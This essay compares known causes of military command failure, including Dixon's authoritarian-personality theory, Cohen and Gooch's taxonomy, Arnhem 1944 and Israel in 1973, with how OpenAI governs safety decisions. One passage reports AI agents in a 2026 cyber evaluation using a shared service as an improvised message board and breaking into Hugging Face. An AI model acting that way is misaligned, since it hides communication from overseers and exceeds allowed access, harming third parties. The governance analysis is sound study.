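# Do the Known Causes of Military Command Failure Appear in Frontier AI Companies?

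## Command failure and how AI companies decide on safety

A command failure is a serious failure caused at least partly by how an organization's leaders received information, made a decision or corrected course, and not by enemy strength or bad luck alone. Most of the writing on such failures concerns armies. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are called frontier AI developers, and they now face some of the same conditions. Their leaders make decisions with incomplete evidence, rely on specialists several levels below them, and compete with rivals. The question is whether the causes that historians and psychologists have found in armies also operate in these companies.

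The question is hard because similar symptoms can have different causes. A warning might never reach a general because the officer who held it feared the general's temper, wanted a promotion that depended on good news, or shared the general's belief that no attack was coming and dismissed the report as noise. Or nobody may have settled whose job it was to receive such warnings. From outside, all of these look like an uninformed general and a lost battle. Replacing the general would fix the problem if the officer had feared the general's temper, but might do nothing in the other cases.

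### Behaviours and explanations

Three behaviours recur in accounts of command failure. The first is suppression of bad news, in which someone withholds, softens, delays or sets aside unwelcome information before it can change a decision. This can happen without anyone lying, for example when someone leaves an awkward paragraph out of a summary. But a leader who hears a warning in full, weighs it and decides against it has not suppressed it, even if the decision turns out badly.

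Clinging to doctrine is harder to identify. Doctrine is an organization's settled belief about how to act, which guides decisions when evidence is incomplete. Every organization needs some, since nobody can reargue first principles in an emergency. Doctrine becomes a problem when people hold to it after the evidence has turned against it, and it is often unclear at the time whether that has happened.

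Retaliation, or punishing dissent, means punishing someone for raising a concern rather than for a separate breach of the rules. When a company fires an employee who raised a concern and also leaked a document, the reason may be either act or both, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

There are two kinds of explanation for these behaviours, one based on personality and the other on structure. The psychologist Norman Dixon argued in 1976 that serious military failures often arise from traits associated with the authoritarian personality, a proposed set that includes submission to authority, conventionality, rigidity and hostility to outsiders. Structural explanations attribute the behaviours to incentives, procedures, information routes or authority, in which case replacing individuals would not solve the problem.

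If personality is the main cause of command failure, failures should follow particular people from post to post and become rarer when they leave, whereas if structure is the main cause, new leaders should repeat the old mistakes. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because leaders choose their advisers and decide what the rules reward, and the rules affect what kind of person rises to lead.

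### Cohen and Gooch's three failures

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch looked for the causes of defeat more in military organizations than in individual commanders. They observed that the same army may win in one situation and fail badly in the next. This is hard to explain by the character of its officers, who are mostly the same people in both.

Cohen and Gooch described three basic failures. An organization fails to learn when it does not absorb lessons from experience. It fails to anticipate when it does not prepare for conditions it could reasonably have foreseen. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Anatomy of the Long War's Failings* (2009) describes anticipation as a peacetime job of identifying key trends and the effects of new technology. An organization fails to adapt when it cannot respond to events that depart from the plan.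 The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt, Innovate, and Adapt Some More* associates learning with the past, anticipation with the future, and adaptation with what Cohen and Gooch call "the changing present".

Their example of a failure to learn is American antisubmarine warfare in 1942, when German submarines sank merchant ships off the US coast even though Britain had been fighting the same kind of campaign for more than two years. Their example of a failure to anticipate is the surprise attack on Israel in 1973. For a failure to adapt, they use the British landing at Gallipoli in August 1915, where troops got ashore against light opposition but their commanders did not press inland in time.

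Failures can also combine. In a review, Doughty (1990), a US Army colonel who then headed the history department at West Point, wrote that in this scheme two kinds of failure together produce an "aggregate" failure, and all three a "catastrophic" one. The scheme's example of an aggregate failure is the defeat of the US Eighth Army in Korea in late 1950, which involved failures to learn and to anticipate. Its example of a catastrophic failure is the collapse of the French army and air force in May and June 1940. A plausible reason for the ranking is that each ability can partly make up for the lack of another. The Eighth Army misjudged what was coming and was routed, but it adapted and recovered within months, while the French forces did not.

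The taxonomy sorts failures by what the organization did not do, but it does not explain why. A failure to anticipate could come from one commander who refuses to believe an attack is coming, or from an intelligence office where people advance by agreeing. Cohen and Gooch addressed this by charting the key problems at each level of an organization and tracing how those problems led to defeat. Doing the same for an AI company requires knowing its levels.

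### How a frontier developer decides

Developers build a model in stages. They first train it on a large body of text and other data, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. They test it along the way, use it inside the company, and eventually release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists the stages as research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each involves its own decision: whether to continue a training run, whether a test is safe to carry out, whether the public should have the model.

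The most detailed written rules cover model releases. Companies publish them in safety frameworks, which link a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's arrangement is a useful example because its documents, mainly the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), are fairly explicit, though Anthropic and other developers divide authority differently.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It defines two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a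 High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

For a proposed release, staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to see its full ability. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower and deeper testing by human experts. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.

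After that, the group no longer controls the matter. The table sets out the decision rights, the rules on who may stop, delay or approve an activity.

| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Members and a chair whom OpenAI's leadership appoints; members serve one-year terms | Assesses and recommends; cannot block, since leadership may decide without it |
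| Leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | Makes the final decision and may accept remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board of directors | Reviews decisions and can require reports from leadership |
| Full board | The directors | May reverse a decision or order a different course |

The safety committee of OpenAI's board became an independent overseer in 2024, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

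So the people who assess the risk owe their positions to the person they advise. Military staffs likewise advise while commanders decide, and the advantage is that one identifiable person answers for the result. But this leaves the board as the only body in the table that can overrule the chief executive, and the board learns much of what it knows from the executives it oversees. How well the arrangement works depends a good deal on whether those executives want to hear bad news, which is partly a matter of personality, and on what they stand to lose by acting on it, whatever their personality.

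Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which is meant to bring the concern to someone able to act on it. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes a separate process for incidents. The first sign of trouble may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams.

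The decision to stop a test can fall to staff far below the chief executive. In June 2026, responders to a security alert during a cyber evaluation found AI agents using a shared software service as an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to top-priority alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure, in which an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

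OpenAI made training, testing and release decisions about a model called Astra in under a month. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and a continuing hold on its largest planned run. It restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

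Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI introduced new controls and let the work that met them continue. By August 18, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, Astra was already at or near the threshold. OpenAI's leaders may have made a real sacrifice to correct course, or they may have fitted the rules to the model they had. The public record, most of which OpenAI wrote, does not show which interpretation is right.

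The rules are still changing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify this. Outsiders cannot always tell even who assesses the risks. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

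### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who works backwards from a disaster is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency, once one knows an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Suppose a monitoring team receives 200 alerts in a month, and one comes from the fault that later causes an accident. An investigator who starts from the accident finds that alert and wonders how anyone could have missed it, but perhaps 30 of the others looked worse at the time. OpenAI conceded in its Hugging Face report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That may well be true, but it does not establish how the signals looked to the people on call. To judge that, investigators need records from the time, ideally including records of false alarms.

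The other trap is selection on failure. Books about military disasters leave out the armies that avoided disaster, so they cannot show how many of those armies had the same faults. Suppose that 8 of 10 failed organizations had been under heavy production pressure, meaning pressure to meet a schedule or output target that competes with caution. If 80 of 100 comparable organizations that did not fail were under the same pressure, the pressure does not help predict failure, because the rate is 80% in both groups. If only 20 of the 100 were, it is a serious warning sign.

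The remedy is to look for organizations with the same traits and a better outcome, but few AI developers fit that description. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 offer some weak evidence. The company held back its largest training run even though its Safety Advisory Group still could not block a decision, so an advisory group's lack of a veto does not by itself guarantee that leaders will press on. The evidence is weak because the pauses came within weeks of a public and embarrassing incident, and because companies choose what to announce. They usually have more reason to publicize a pause than a near miss that nobody outside noticed.

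### A test for each case

Four questions help to tell the explanations apart, and they apply to the military and the company cases alike.

1. Who knew what, and when?
2. Whom did they tell?
3. What could that person lose or gain by acting?
4. Would a different leader probably have acted differently?

The first question guards against hindsight by limiting the inquiry to the information people had at the time. The second traces how far the warning got. If it stopped with someone who had no authority to act and no obligation to pass it on, that is strong initial evidence for the structural explanation. If it reached the top, the third question matters more. When listening would have cost the leader a launch date, a promotion or a war, most successors would have had the same incentive to ignore the warning. Personality is a more likely explanation if the leader had little to lose by acting and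 still refused, or if the leader retaliated against the person who gave the warning.

The answer to the fourth question decides between the two families, but nobody can answer it directly because events happened only once. Comparing leaders can provide indirect evidence. Sometimes a successor took over the same post under the same rules, or a colleague of equal rank saw the same report and reached a different conclusion. If several leaders with very different temperaments made the same mistake in turn, that would point to structure. In many cases the records are too thin for any of these comparisons, and the answer has to remain "unknown" even if there are vivid stories about the person in charge.

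## Arnhem 1944 and the authoritarian personality

In September 1944 Brian Urquhart, a 25-year-old major, headed intelligence for the British Airborne Corps, which was preparing to land a division by parachute and glider near the Dutch city of Arnhem. He believed German armour was close to the landing zones, so he warned his commander and showed him photographs of tanks. Shortly before the landings he was put on medical leave he had not asked for. The Germans then destroyed most of the division.

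Arnhem is the last case history Norman Dixon used to support his theory that a certain kind of personality makes generals fail. It may be the best-known example of commanders ignoring intelligence. Historians have learned a good deal about the battle since Dixon wrote, including what the tanks in the reconnaissance photographs probably were, so it is a better test of his theory than most of his cases.

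### The warning

The operation, codenamed Market Garden, was Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery's plan to cross the Rhine and defeat Germany before the end of 1944. Airborne troops would seize a series of bridges across the Netherlands, the farthest at Arnhem. Tanks would drive 64 miles up a single raised road to relieve them, reaching Arnhem within 48 hours. About 35,000 troops went in by air after roughly a week of preparation, according to *Operation Market Garden at 80* by NCAP, Britain's national archive of aerial photographs.

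Urquhart's commander was Lieutenant General Frederick "Boy" Browning, who had recruited him in 1941. Urquhart told his story to Cornelius Ryan, whose book *A Bridge Too Far* (1974) made it famous. Urquhart had grown uneasy about reports of German armour, and then received several photographs of tanks parked under trees. Browning and his chief of staff showed little interest, and Browning doubted that the tanks even worked. Dixon, in *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence*, adds that the corps medical officer then visited Urquhart and suggested leave, on the grounds that he was exhausted.

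Urquhart may really have been exhausted, although the timing suggests retaliation. ParaData, an archive of British airborne forces, records that within a few days he was on his way to rejoin Browning's command in the Netherlands. If Browning had wanted to punish him, he would probably have kept him away longer. The film of Ryan's book has also influenced how the story is told. As Diamond explains, it turns Urquhart into a fictional officer called Fuller, whose sharp exchanges with Browning were written by a screenwriter and are not evidence of what either man said.

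Urquhart was one of several people who raised the alarm. *Arnhem* (Ritchie, 2024), a study published by Britain's Ministry of Defence, reconstructs what the Allied headquarters knew and when. The main worry was two armoured divisions, the 9th and 10th SS Panzer, which had escaped from Normandy with heavy losses.

| September 1944 | Source | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Decrypted German signals | Both divisions have orders to rest and refit in an area that includes Arnhem | Montgomery's headquarters is sceptical; Browning tells senior officers of the division on the 7th |
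| About 8–10 | Several sources | German troops are strengthening the area | General Miles Dempsey, commanding the British Second Army, proposes crossing elsewhere; Montgomery keeps Arnhem but triples the airborne force |
| 11–13 | Dutch resistance | Parts of the 9th SS have reached Arnhem | Montgomery's intelligence staff think this possible but unproven |
| 12 | Air photographs | Tanks stand in a forest north of Arnhem | Browning doubts that they work |
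| From 14 | Dutch resistance | The 9th SS is at specific places just northeast of Arnhem | General Eisenhower's chief of staff asks Montgomery to land a second division there; Montgomery refuses |

Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, later recalled that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea". The 1st Airborne Division went in as planned, and its strength fell from about 10,000 men to less than a quarter of that. Dixon puts total Allied losses at more than 17,000 killed, wounded and missing.

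### Dixon's argument

Dixon served ten years in the Royal Engineers, mostly in bomb disposal, before becoming an experimental psychologist. He began by rejecting the explanation he heard most often, that commanders fail because they are stupid, which he called the "bloody fool theory". He pointed out that it does not explain how stupid men become senior commanders, or why armies attract, promote and tolerate them. He thought Arnhem was especially hard to explain this way, since its planners were as intelligent and conscientious as any in history.

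He looked instead for a pattern across about a century of mostly British disasters, and listed 14 symptoms of military incompetence:

- wasting lives and other human resources
- clinging to outworn tradition, failing to learn from experience, and neglecting or misusing new technology
- rejecting information that is unpleasant or conflicts with preconceptions
- underestimating the enemy and overestimating one's own side
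- indecision, and giving up the role of decision-maker
- persisting obstinately in a task despite strong contrary evidence
- failing to exploit an advantage
- failing to reconnoitre properly
- a liking for frontal assaults, often on the enemy's strongest point
- preferring brute force to a clever ruse
- failing to use surprise or deception
- being too ready to find scapegoats
- suppressing or distorting news from the front, usually in the name of morale or security
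- believing in mystical forces such as fate or bad luck

Dixon wrote that Market Garden showed all the symptoms of high-level incompetence. It clearly showed some of them, above all the rejection of unpleasant information. But it is hard to see how landing three divisions from the air behind enemy lines shows indecision, a liking for frontal assaults or a neglect of surprise. Dixon's list also contains near opposites, such as indecision and obstinacy. A general may match one of these whether or not he changes his mind, so almost any defeat will match several entries.

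The theory behind the list starts from an army's need to train people to be violent towards the enemy but orderly and submissive towards their superiors. The army therefore controls violence through rank, drill, ritual and rules, including the polishing and parading that soldiers call "bull". These practices have uses, such as cohesion and obedience under fire. But in peacetime, when no combat tests whether an officer can fight, the army can easily come to value the practices for their own sake.

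According to Dixon, this makes everyone in the army a little more rigid, because drill teaches people to follow a procedure instead of thinking. It also attracts a minority with a particular need for order. He believed these people had been anxious since childhood about their own aggression and about disorder in general, and felt comfortable in an institution that controls both. He compared them to an alcoholic who joins Alcoholics Anonymous and finds fellow sufferers and ways of coping.

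The army then promotes them steadily because it rewards conformity, obedience and physical bravery, which also win the approval that an insecure person craves. Officers who care little for approval do less well. One of Dixon's examples is Major General Eric Dorman-Smith, a gifted and outspoken staff officer who lost his post in Cairo in 1942 and whose many enemies in the army kept him from rebuilding his career.

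Dixon distinguished between two kinds of ambition. Some officers want to be good at their profession, and they can reach the top only by being good at it. Others want to relieve doubts about their own worth and are driven mainly by fear of failure. An officer of the second kind may rise a long way without much ability. He tends to be secretive, to resent criticism, and to choose subordinates less able than himself, who will not show him up. He may be extremely brave, because he fears disgrace more than death, but still lack the moral courage to admit a mistake.

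Such a general finds bad news hard to bear, for reasons that have little to do with his intelligence. He takes a report that his plan is unsound as a report that he has failed. Ambiguous evidence makes him nearly as uncomfortable, so he settles on one interpretation early and defends it. He may not realize he is doing this. Dixon cited an American experiment from 1954 in which people who scored high for authoritarianism had more trouble than others recognizing threatening messages they were shown, and a later study that found the same for spoken words. If generals of this type are slower to perceive threats, a better intelligence service would not help them much.

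### The F-scale and its successor

For evidence that such a personality exists, Dixon relied on *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) by Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford. They worked at Berkeley in the aftermath of the Holocaust and wanted to know whether some people are especially open to fascism. They gave questionnaires on prejudice and politics to more than 2,000 Americans, then interviewed those who scored very high or very low on prejudice.

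Their best-known questionnaire was the F-scale, with F for fascism. It asked people how far they agreed with general statements, for example that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues a child can learn, that people fall into two classes, the weak and the strong, or that an insult to one's honour should always bring punishment. The statements were meant to detect nine traits:

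- rigid attachment to conventional values
- submission to the authorities of one's own group
- aggression towards people who break its rules
- dislike of the imaginative and tender-minded
- superstition and thinking in stereotypes
- preoccupation with power and toughness
- cynicism and general hostility
- a belief that wild and dangerous things go on in the world
- exaggerated concern with other people's sex lives

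The Berkeley researchers traced these traits to harsh parents who were anxious about their social status. They thought a child who could not be angry with his parents learned to idealize them and turned the anger on outsiders. This part of the work has not held up well, because it depends on psychoanalytic theory and on what adults said about their childhoods, and prejudiced people may simply remember their parents differently.

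A more basic flaw was that agreeing with any statement on the scale raised the score. Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content, so they scored as authoritarian. Suppose each answer scores from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. Someone who mildly agrees with everything scores 5 on every item, above the midpoint of 4. If half the statements are reversed, so that agreement lowers the score, the same person scores 5 on one half and 3 on the other, and averages 4.

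The Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer built a balanced scale of this kind and described it in *Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (1981). He also found that most of the nine traits did not correlate well with one another, so he kept three: submission to established authorities, aggression in their name, and conventionalism. By "right-wing" he meant deferring to whatever authorities are established, so a loyal communist in the Soviet Union could score high. Altemeyer's book came out five years after Dixon's, so Dixon had to rely on studies that used the older scale or similar ones. Other researchers have studied narrower traits, such as the need for cognitive closure, which is the desire for a firm answer rather than continued uncertainty.

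The flaw matters particularly for soldiers. An army trains recruits to say yes to those in charge, and they may well answer a psychologist's questionnaire the same way. A soldier's high F-scale score could reflect that habit as much as any deeper trait.

### Do armies select such people or make them?

Dixon's theory is that armies select authoritarian people, that army life makes people more authoritarian, and that authoritarian people command worse. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, because any one of them could be true without the others.

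Some evidence supports selection. Dixon reported that military personnel, including officer cadets, scored higher for authoritarianism than people who did not choose a military career. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), by Joshua Jackson and colleagues, used a better method, following more than a thousand young German men from school onwards. Those who chose military service had already been less agreeable, less open to new experience and less prone to worry at school. Low openness fits Dixon's account, but low anxiety does not, because he thought anxiety drew authoritarian men to the army. However, the study measured general personality traits, not authoritarianism itself.

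The evidence that armies produce authoritarians is weaker. Donald Campbell and Thelma McCormack, in *Military Experience and Attitudes Toward Authority* (1957), tested US Air Force cadets when they began training and again about a year later. They expected authoritarianism to rise, but it fell. The air force may not resemble the infantry, and aircrew training rewards independent judgment more than drill does. Jackson and colleagues did find that recruits were less agreeable after training than men in a civilian comparison group, and that the difference was still there five years later. But less agreeable people are not necessarily more submissive, and may even be less so.

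The claim about command matters most but has the least direct evidence. Dixon cited laboratory work by William Haythorn and colleagues, who found that groups with low F-scale scores dealt with a shared problem more effectively than groups with high scores. The leaders who emerged in the low-scoring groups were more sensitive to others and gave fewer direct orders. This is suggestive, but a small group solving a problem in a laboratory is very different from an army headquarters. Dixon had no test scores for the generals he wrote about, so he could not show that the worse ones were more authoritarian.

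Average scores among cadets would not settle the matter anyway, because Dixon's argument concerns the few who reach the top, and promotion might filter out authoritarians as easily as favour them. A company that recruits researchers is unlikely to attract people who love drill, so even good evidence that armies select authoritarians would reveal little about AI developers. But if people who find criticism threatening make worse leaders wherever they are, that would apply to AI companies too.

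### What the photographs showed

For decades nobody could find Urquhart's photographs. In 2014 an image turned up in a collection at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. It showed tanks and other vehicles in the Deelerwoud, a forest a few miles north of Arnhem. Ritchie traced it to Flight Lieutenant Brian Fuge, who took it and 941 other frames from a Spitfire on 12 September.

The tanks were old. The ones Ritchie could identify were Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs with short guns, and by then the German army no longer used Panzer IIIs in the front line. He concluded that they did not belong to the SS divisions. They probably belonged to a training and replacement regiment of the Hermann Goering Division, which had long used the area for exercises. On 11 September its remaining units received orders to move south to Eindhoven. When a second aircraft photographed the forest later on the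 12th, the tanks had gone.

Five days later the regiment's tanks were near Son, far to the south of Arnhem, when American paratroopers landed beside them. Allied aircraft attacked, and the crews fled. One tank got away. So the tanks Urquhart showed Browning almost certainly played no part in the fighting at Arnhem. Ritchie suspects they were among the regiment's least serviceable vehicles. If so, Browning's notorious remark may have been close to the truth.

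Urquhart's account also changed. He told Ryan that he had simply received the photographs, but wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for a special low-level flight to convince Browning. Ritchie finds the earlier version more believable. The squadron's low-level cameras faced forward and were useful only if the pilot already knew the target's position, and the squadron's careful records show no such flight. Urquhart probably saw enlargements of Fuge's high-altitude pictures. Another officer, Anthony Hibbert, remembered Urquhart showing pictures of tanks in woods on about the same date, so Urquhart did not invent the episode.

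Urquhart still had reason to worry. The two SS divisions were near Arnhem, as the decrypts and the Dutch resistance had indicated. They had lost nearly all their tanks but kept armoured cars, half-tracks and some heavy weapons, and before the Normandy landings they had trained intensively to fight airborne troops. The Germans reinforced them with trainees, convalescents, sailors and garrison troops, many of them within 24 hours. Most of the German tanks at Arnhem arrived from elsewhere after the airborne landings. Ritchie thinks the speed of this response, which no Allied source had predicted, probably did more than anything else to decide the battle.

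### Was the decision defensible?

Montgomery had reasons for going ahead. The Germans were retreating in disorder after their rout in Normandy, so an order to refit at Arnhem did not prove that the troops had arrived. No further decrypts placed the SS divisions in the area after 6 September. His staff believed the divisions were too weak to matter, and were right that they were short of tanks. He had also responded to the early warnings by enlarging the force from one division to three, and the troops carried anti-tank guns because they expected to meet some armour. Montgomery later wrote that they had known the corps was there but "were wrong in supposing that it could not fight effectively".

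But the tanks were only a small part of the evidence. Other air photographs showed a growing number of guns around the bridges, and ground so cut up by ditches that gliders could not land near the Arnhem bridge. They also showed thousands of troops from the German 15th Army escaping by ferry across the Scheldt estuary. At least three of the divisions that escaped later fought in the battle. Antony Beevor, a historian of the war, thinks the plan was doomed from the start. Ritchie is more cautious about the photographs, but he too concludes that the intelligence as a whole made Arnhem a poor choice for this kind of operation.

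Keeping Arnhem as the objective on 10 September was therefore a gamble that a reasonable commander might have taken. Montgomery's refusal a few days later to reconsider how many troops to land there is harder to defend. Bedell Smith's proposal had a drawback, because the second division might have come from the American landings farther south. But according to Bedell Smith, Montgomery dismissed the objection without weighing that drawback.

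Personality may have played a part in that. Dempsey had read much the same reports as Montgomery's staff and wanted to cross the Rhine at Wesel instead, which suggests that a different commander might have chosen differently. But Montgomery is an odd example of Dixon's type. Dixon presented him as a commander who courted publicity and cared so little for approval that other officers disliked hearing his name. Montgomery's head of intelligence, Brigadier Edgar Williams, fits even less well. He was an Oxford academic who had joined the army in 1939, and he stuck to his view of the SS divisions even after they were fighting Allied troops. Major General Kenneth Strong, whose reports alarmed Eisenhower's headquarters, was a career officer who had spent years working his way up through army intelligence. If armies mainly attract and promote closed minds, we would expect the academic to have raised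 the alarm and the career officer to have stuck to his view.

Incentives and the way information travelled explain more of what happened. Montgomery wanted to reach Germany before the Americans. The British Chiefs of Staff backed Arnhem because an advance there could cut off the launch areas of the V-2 rockets, which began hitting London on 8 September. Any British commander in Montgomery's place would have felt at least the pressure to stop the V-2s.

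Information also became less alarming as it moved through the headquarters. To protect the secret that the Allies were reading German signals, staff told the airborne troops that the decrypted information came from prisoners and other sources, which probably made it look less reliable than it was. The airborne headquarters in England depended on Montgomery's and Dempsey's staffs in Belgium for most of its other intelligence, and Dempsey's staff came to share Montgomery's view once the larger plan was settled. On 13 September the 1st Airborne Division's own summary still warned of up to 10,000 German troops north of Arnhem, possibly the remains of one or two armoured divisions. The next day's summary was more optimistic, after a visiting officer had brought back the view from Belgium that there was "no direct evidence" of much more than anti-aircraft guns. This did not require anyone to hide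 information. Browning, whom the popular story blames for burying the warning, had briefed senior officers on the SS divisions a week earlier. One of them, Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to take the bridge, admitted after the war that he had never considered the divisions in his plan.

### Objections to Dixon, and the best case for him

Dixon expected trained historians to hate his method. He described his case histories as "deliberately selective and deliberately superficial", arguing that a pattern shows up only when one removes the surrounding detail. The danger is that whoever does so already knows which pattern he wants to find. A US Army officer who reviewed the book favourably in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* (2017) could see no reason for choosing British disasters except that Dixon was writing about what he knew. Dixon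 did contrast his failures with commanders he admired, such as Wellington and Nelson, but he also selected those examples himself.

Dixon's evidence also comes from a narrow period. Regimental Rogue's *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* reproduces a 2012 guide from Sandhurst, the British Army's officer academy. The guide notes that Dixon based many of his hypotheses on officers from private boarding schools. The army now recruits more widely. According to the guide, modern officers will probably also struggle with Dixon's interest in toilet training, which he thought could leave a child with a lifelong need for order.

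A deeper problem is that Dixon diagnosed men he could not examine. He linked the asthma of Douglas Haig, who commanded the British armies in France from late 1915, to an unresolved childhood conflict over dependency. No record from 1915 could confirm that or rule it out. Dixon also thought Haig a clear example of a man driven by damaged self-esteem, but Haig still held the command in 1918, when his armies won the war's last great offensives. If a man with the same traits can preside over both the Somme and those victories, his personality cannot fully explain either.

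*Failed hopes* (1976), a reader's letter in The Spectator, made a simpler objection, that people often fail when they face something new, citing bridges that fall down and ships that sink on their maiden voyages. A general faces something new in nearly every battle, so some disasters will happen whatever his character. This is a fair warning against blaming every defeat on character, but it does not explain why a general would refuse a precaution that his chief engineer has urged on him more than once.

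Dixon's theory explains Singapore better than Arnhem. Brigadier Ivan Simson, the chief engineer in Malaya, repeatedly asked Lieutenant General Arthur Percival to build defences on the island's north shore before the Japanese arrived. The materials were ready. Dixon, following an earlier historian, recounts that Percival refused because he thought such defences would be bad for morale. His superior, General Archibald Wavell, told him that it would be much worse for morale if the Japanese drove the troops on the mainland back onto the island. Winston Churchill then sent detailed instructions for the same measures, but Percival delayed until he could no longer get the civilian labour. He had little to gain by refusing, and his superiors wanted him to act. He was not stupid either, as he had a brilliant record at staff college. Incentives and missing information do not explain his conduct well.

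Dixon also claimed less than his critics sometimes imply. He wrote about a minority of commanders and said that good ones outnumber them. He compared his approach to studying metal fatigue as a cause of air crashes, which doesn't mean denying that bad weather causes them too. His theory is also partly structural. If an army's system of rewards keeps selecting anxious conformists, dismissing one will not help much, because the same system will select his replacement.

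Even Percival may have had another reason for opposing defences. Simson wondered whether Percival had been taught in his military training that defensive works harm morale, and had never questioned it. Other senior officers seem to have thought the same way. Major General Gordon Bennett, who commanded the Australians in Malaya and had a very different temperament, also opposed building defences. If Simson was right, Percival was following doctrine, and a calmer man with the same training might have done the same.

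## Israel's intelligence failures of 1973 and 2023

Dixon had to infer what his generals were thinking from memoirs and other people's histories. The evidence about why Israel failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 6 October 1973 is much better, because a state commission began questioning those responsible within weeks of the ceasefire. Israel then reformed its intelligence services to prevent a repetition. It was again unprepared when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023 and killed more than 1,200 people. The same institution had failed twice, under different people and despite the reforms.

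### The concept

Israel's regular army was small in 1973, and its defence depended on calling up reservists, which took about two days. The generals counted on military intelligence, known by its Hebrew acronym Aman, to give them at least that much notice.

Aman based its forecasts on an assessment that Israelis later called "the concept". It held that Egypt would not start a full-scale war until it had aircraft that could hit Israel's air bases, and probably also missiles that could threaten its cities, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so Aman concluded that neither country would attack.

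This belief was reasonable at first. Israel had destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground in 1967, and Egyptian officers did not want to fight under those conditions again. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, had also given Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, material showing that Egypt's leaders reasoned this way. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals that he would fight with the weapons he had. He wanted only to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip on the far bank, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect his troops. Sadat had dropped the policy that the concept described, but Aman's analysts still assumed that Egypt would wait for the bombers.

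Experience seemed to prove them right. Egypt held large exercises every autumn and had called up and released reservists many times during 1973. That spring, Marwan and others warned of an attack. The chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, put the army on higher alert, while the head of Aman, Major General Eli Zeira, said war was unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. Sadat later said he had considered attacking in May but postponed it. If so, Zeira had been right partly by luck.

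By early October, Egyptian troops were massing at the canal for what Egypt said was another exercise. Syria had moved its armour forward, which Aman attributed to fear of an Israeli strike, since Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September. Then Soviet advisers' families began leaving both countries, and analysts wondered whether the Arabs had quarrelled with Moscow. In a report he drafted on 5 October, Lieutenant Colonel Yona Bandman, head of Aman's Egyptian desk, described the signs of an attack at length but concluded that the probability of war was low. Aman needed a different innocent explanation for each sign, although a coming war would have explained them all.

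INSS (2025), an Israeli security research institute, notes that studies of surprise attacks, including the 1973 attack on Israel, found that analysts had reliable warnings but misinterpreted them. Roberta Wohlstetter's classic 1962 study of Pearl Harbor had instead blamed a lack of concrete warnings and the difficulty of telling signals from noise.

### Where the lieutenant's warnings stopped

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov tracked Egyptian units for Israel's Southern Command, which faced the canal. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts that on 1 and 3 October he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents on Egypt's preparations for war. In them, Siman-Tov argued that the exercise might be cover for an attack. Gedalia did not send the documents to Aman's headquarters and left Siman-Tov's argument out of the command's report. He explained that headquarters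 had already judged the movements to be an exercise.

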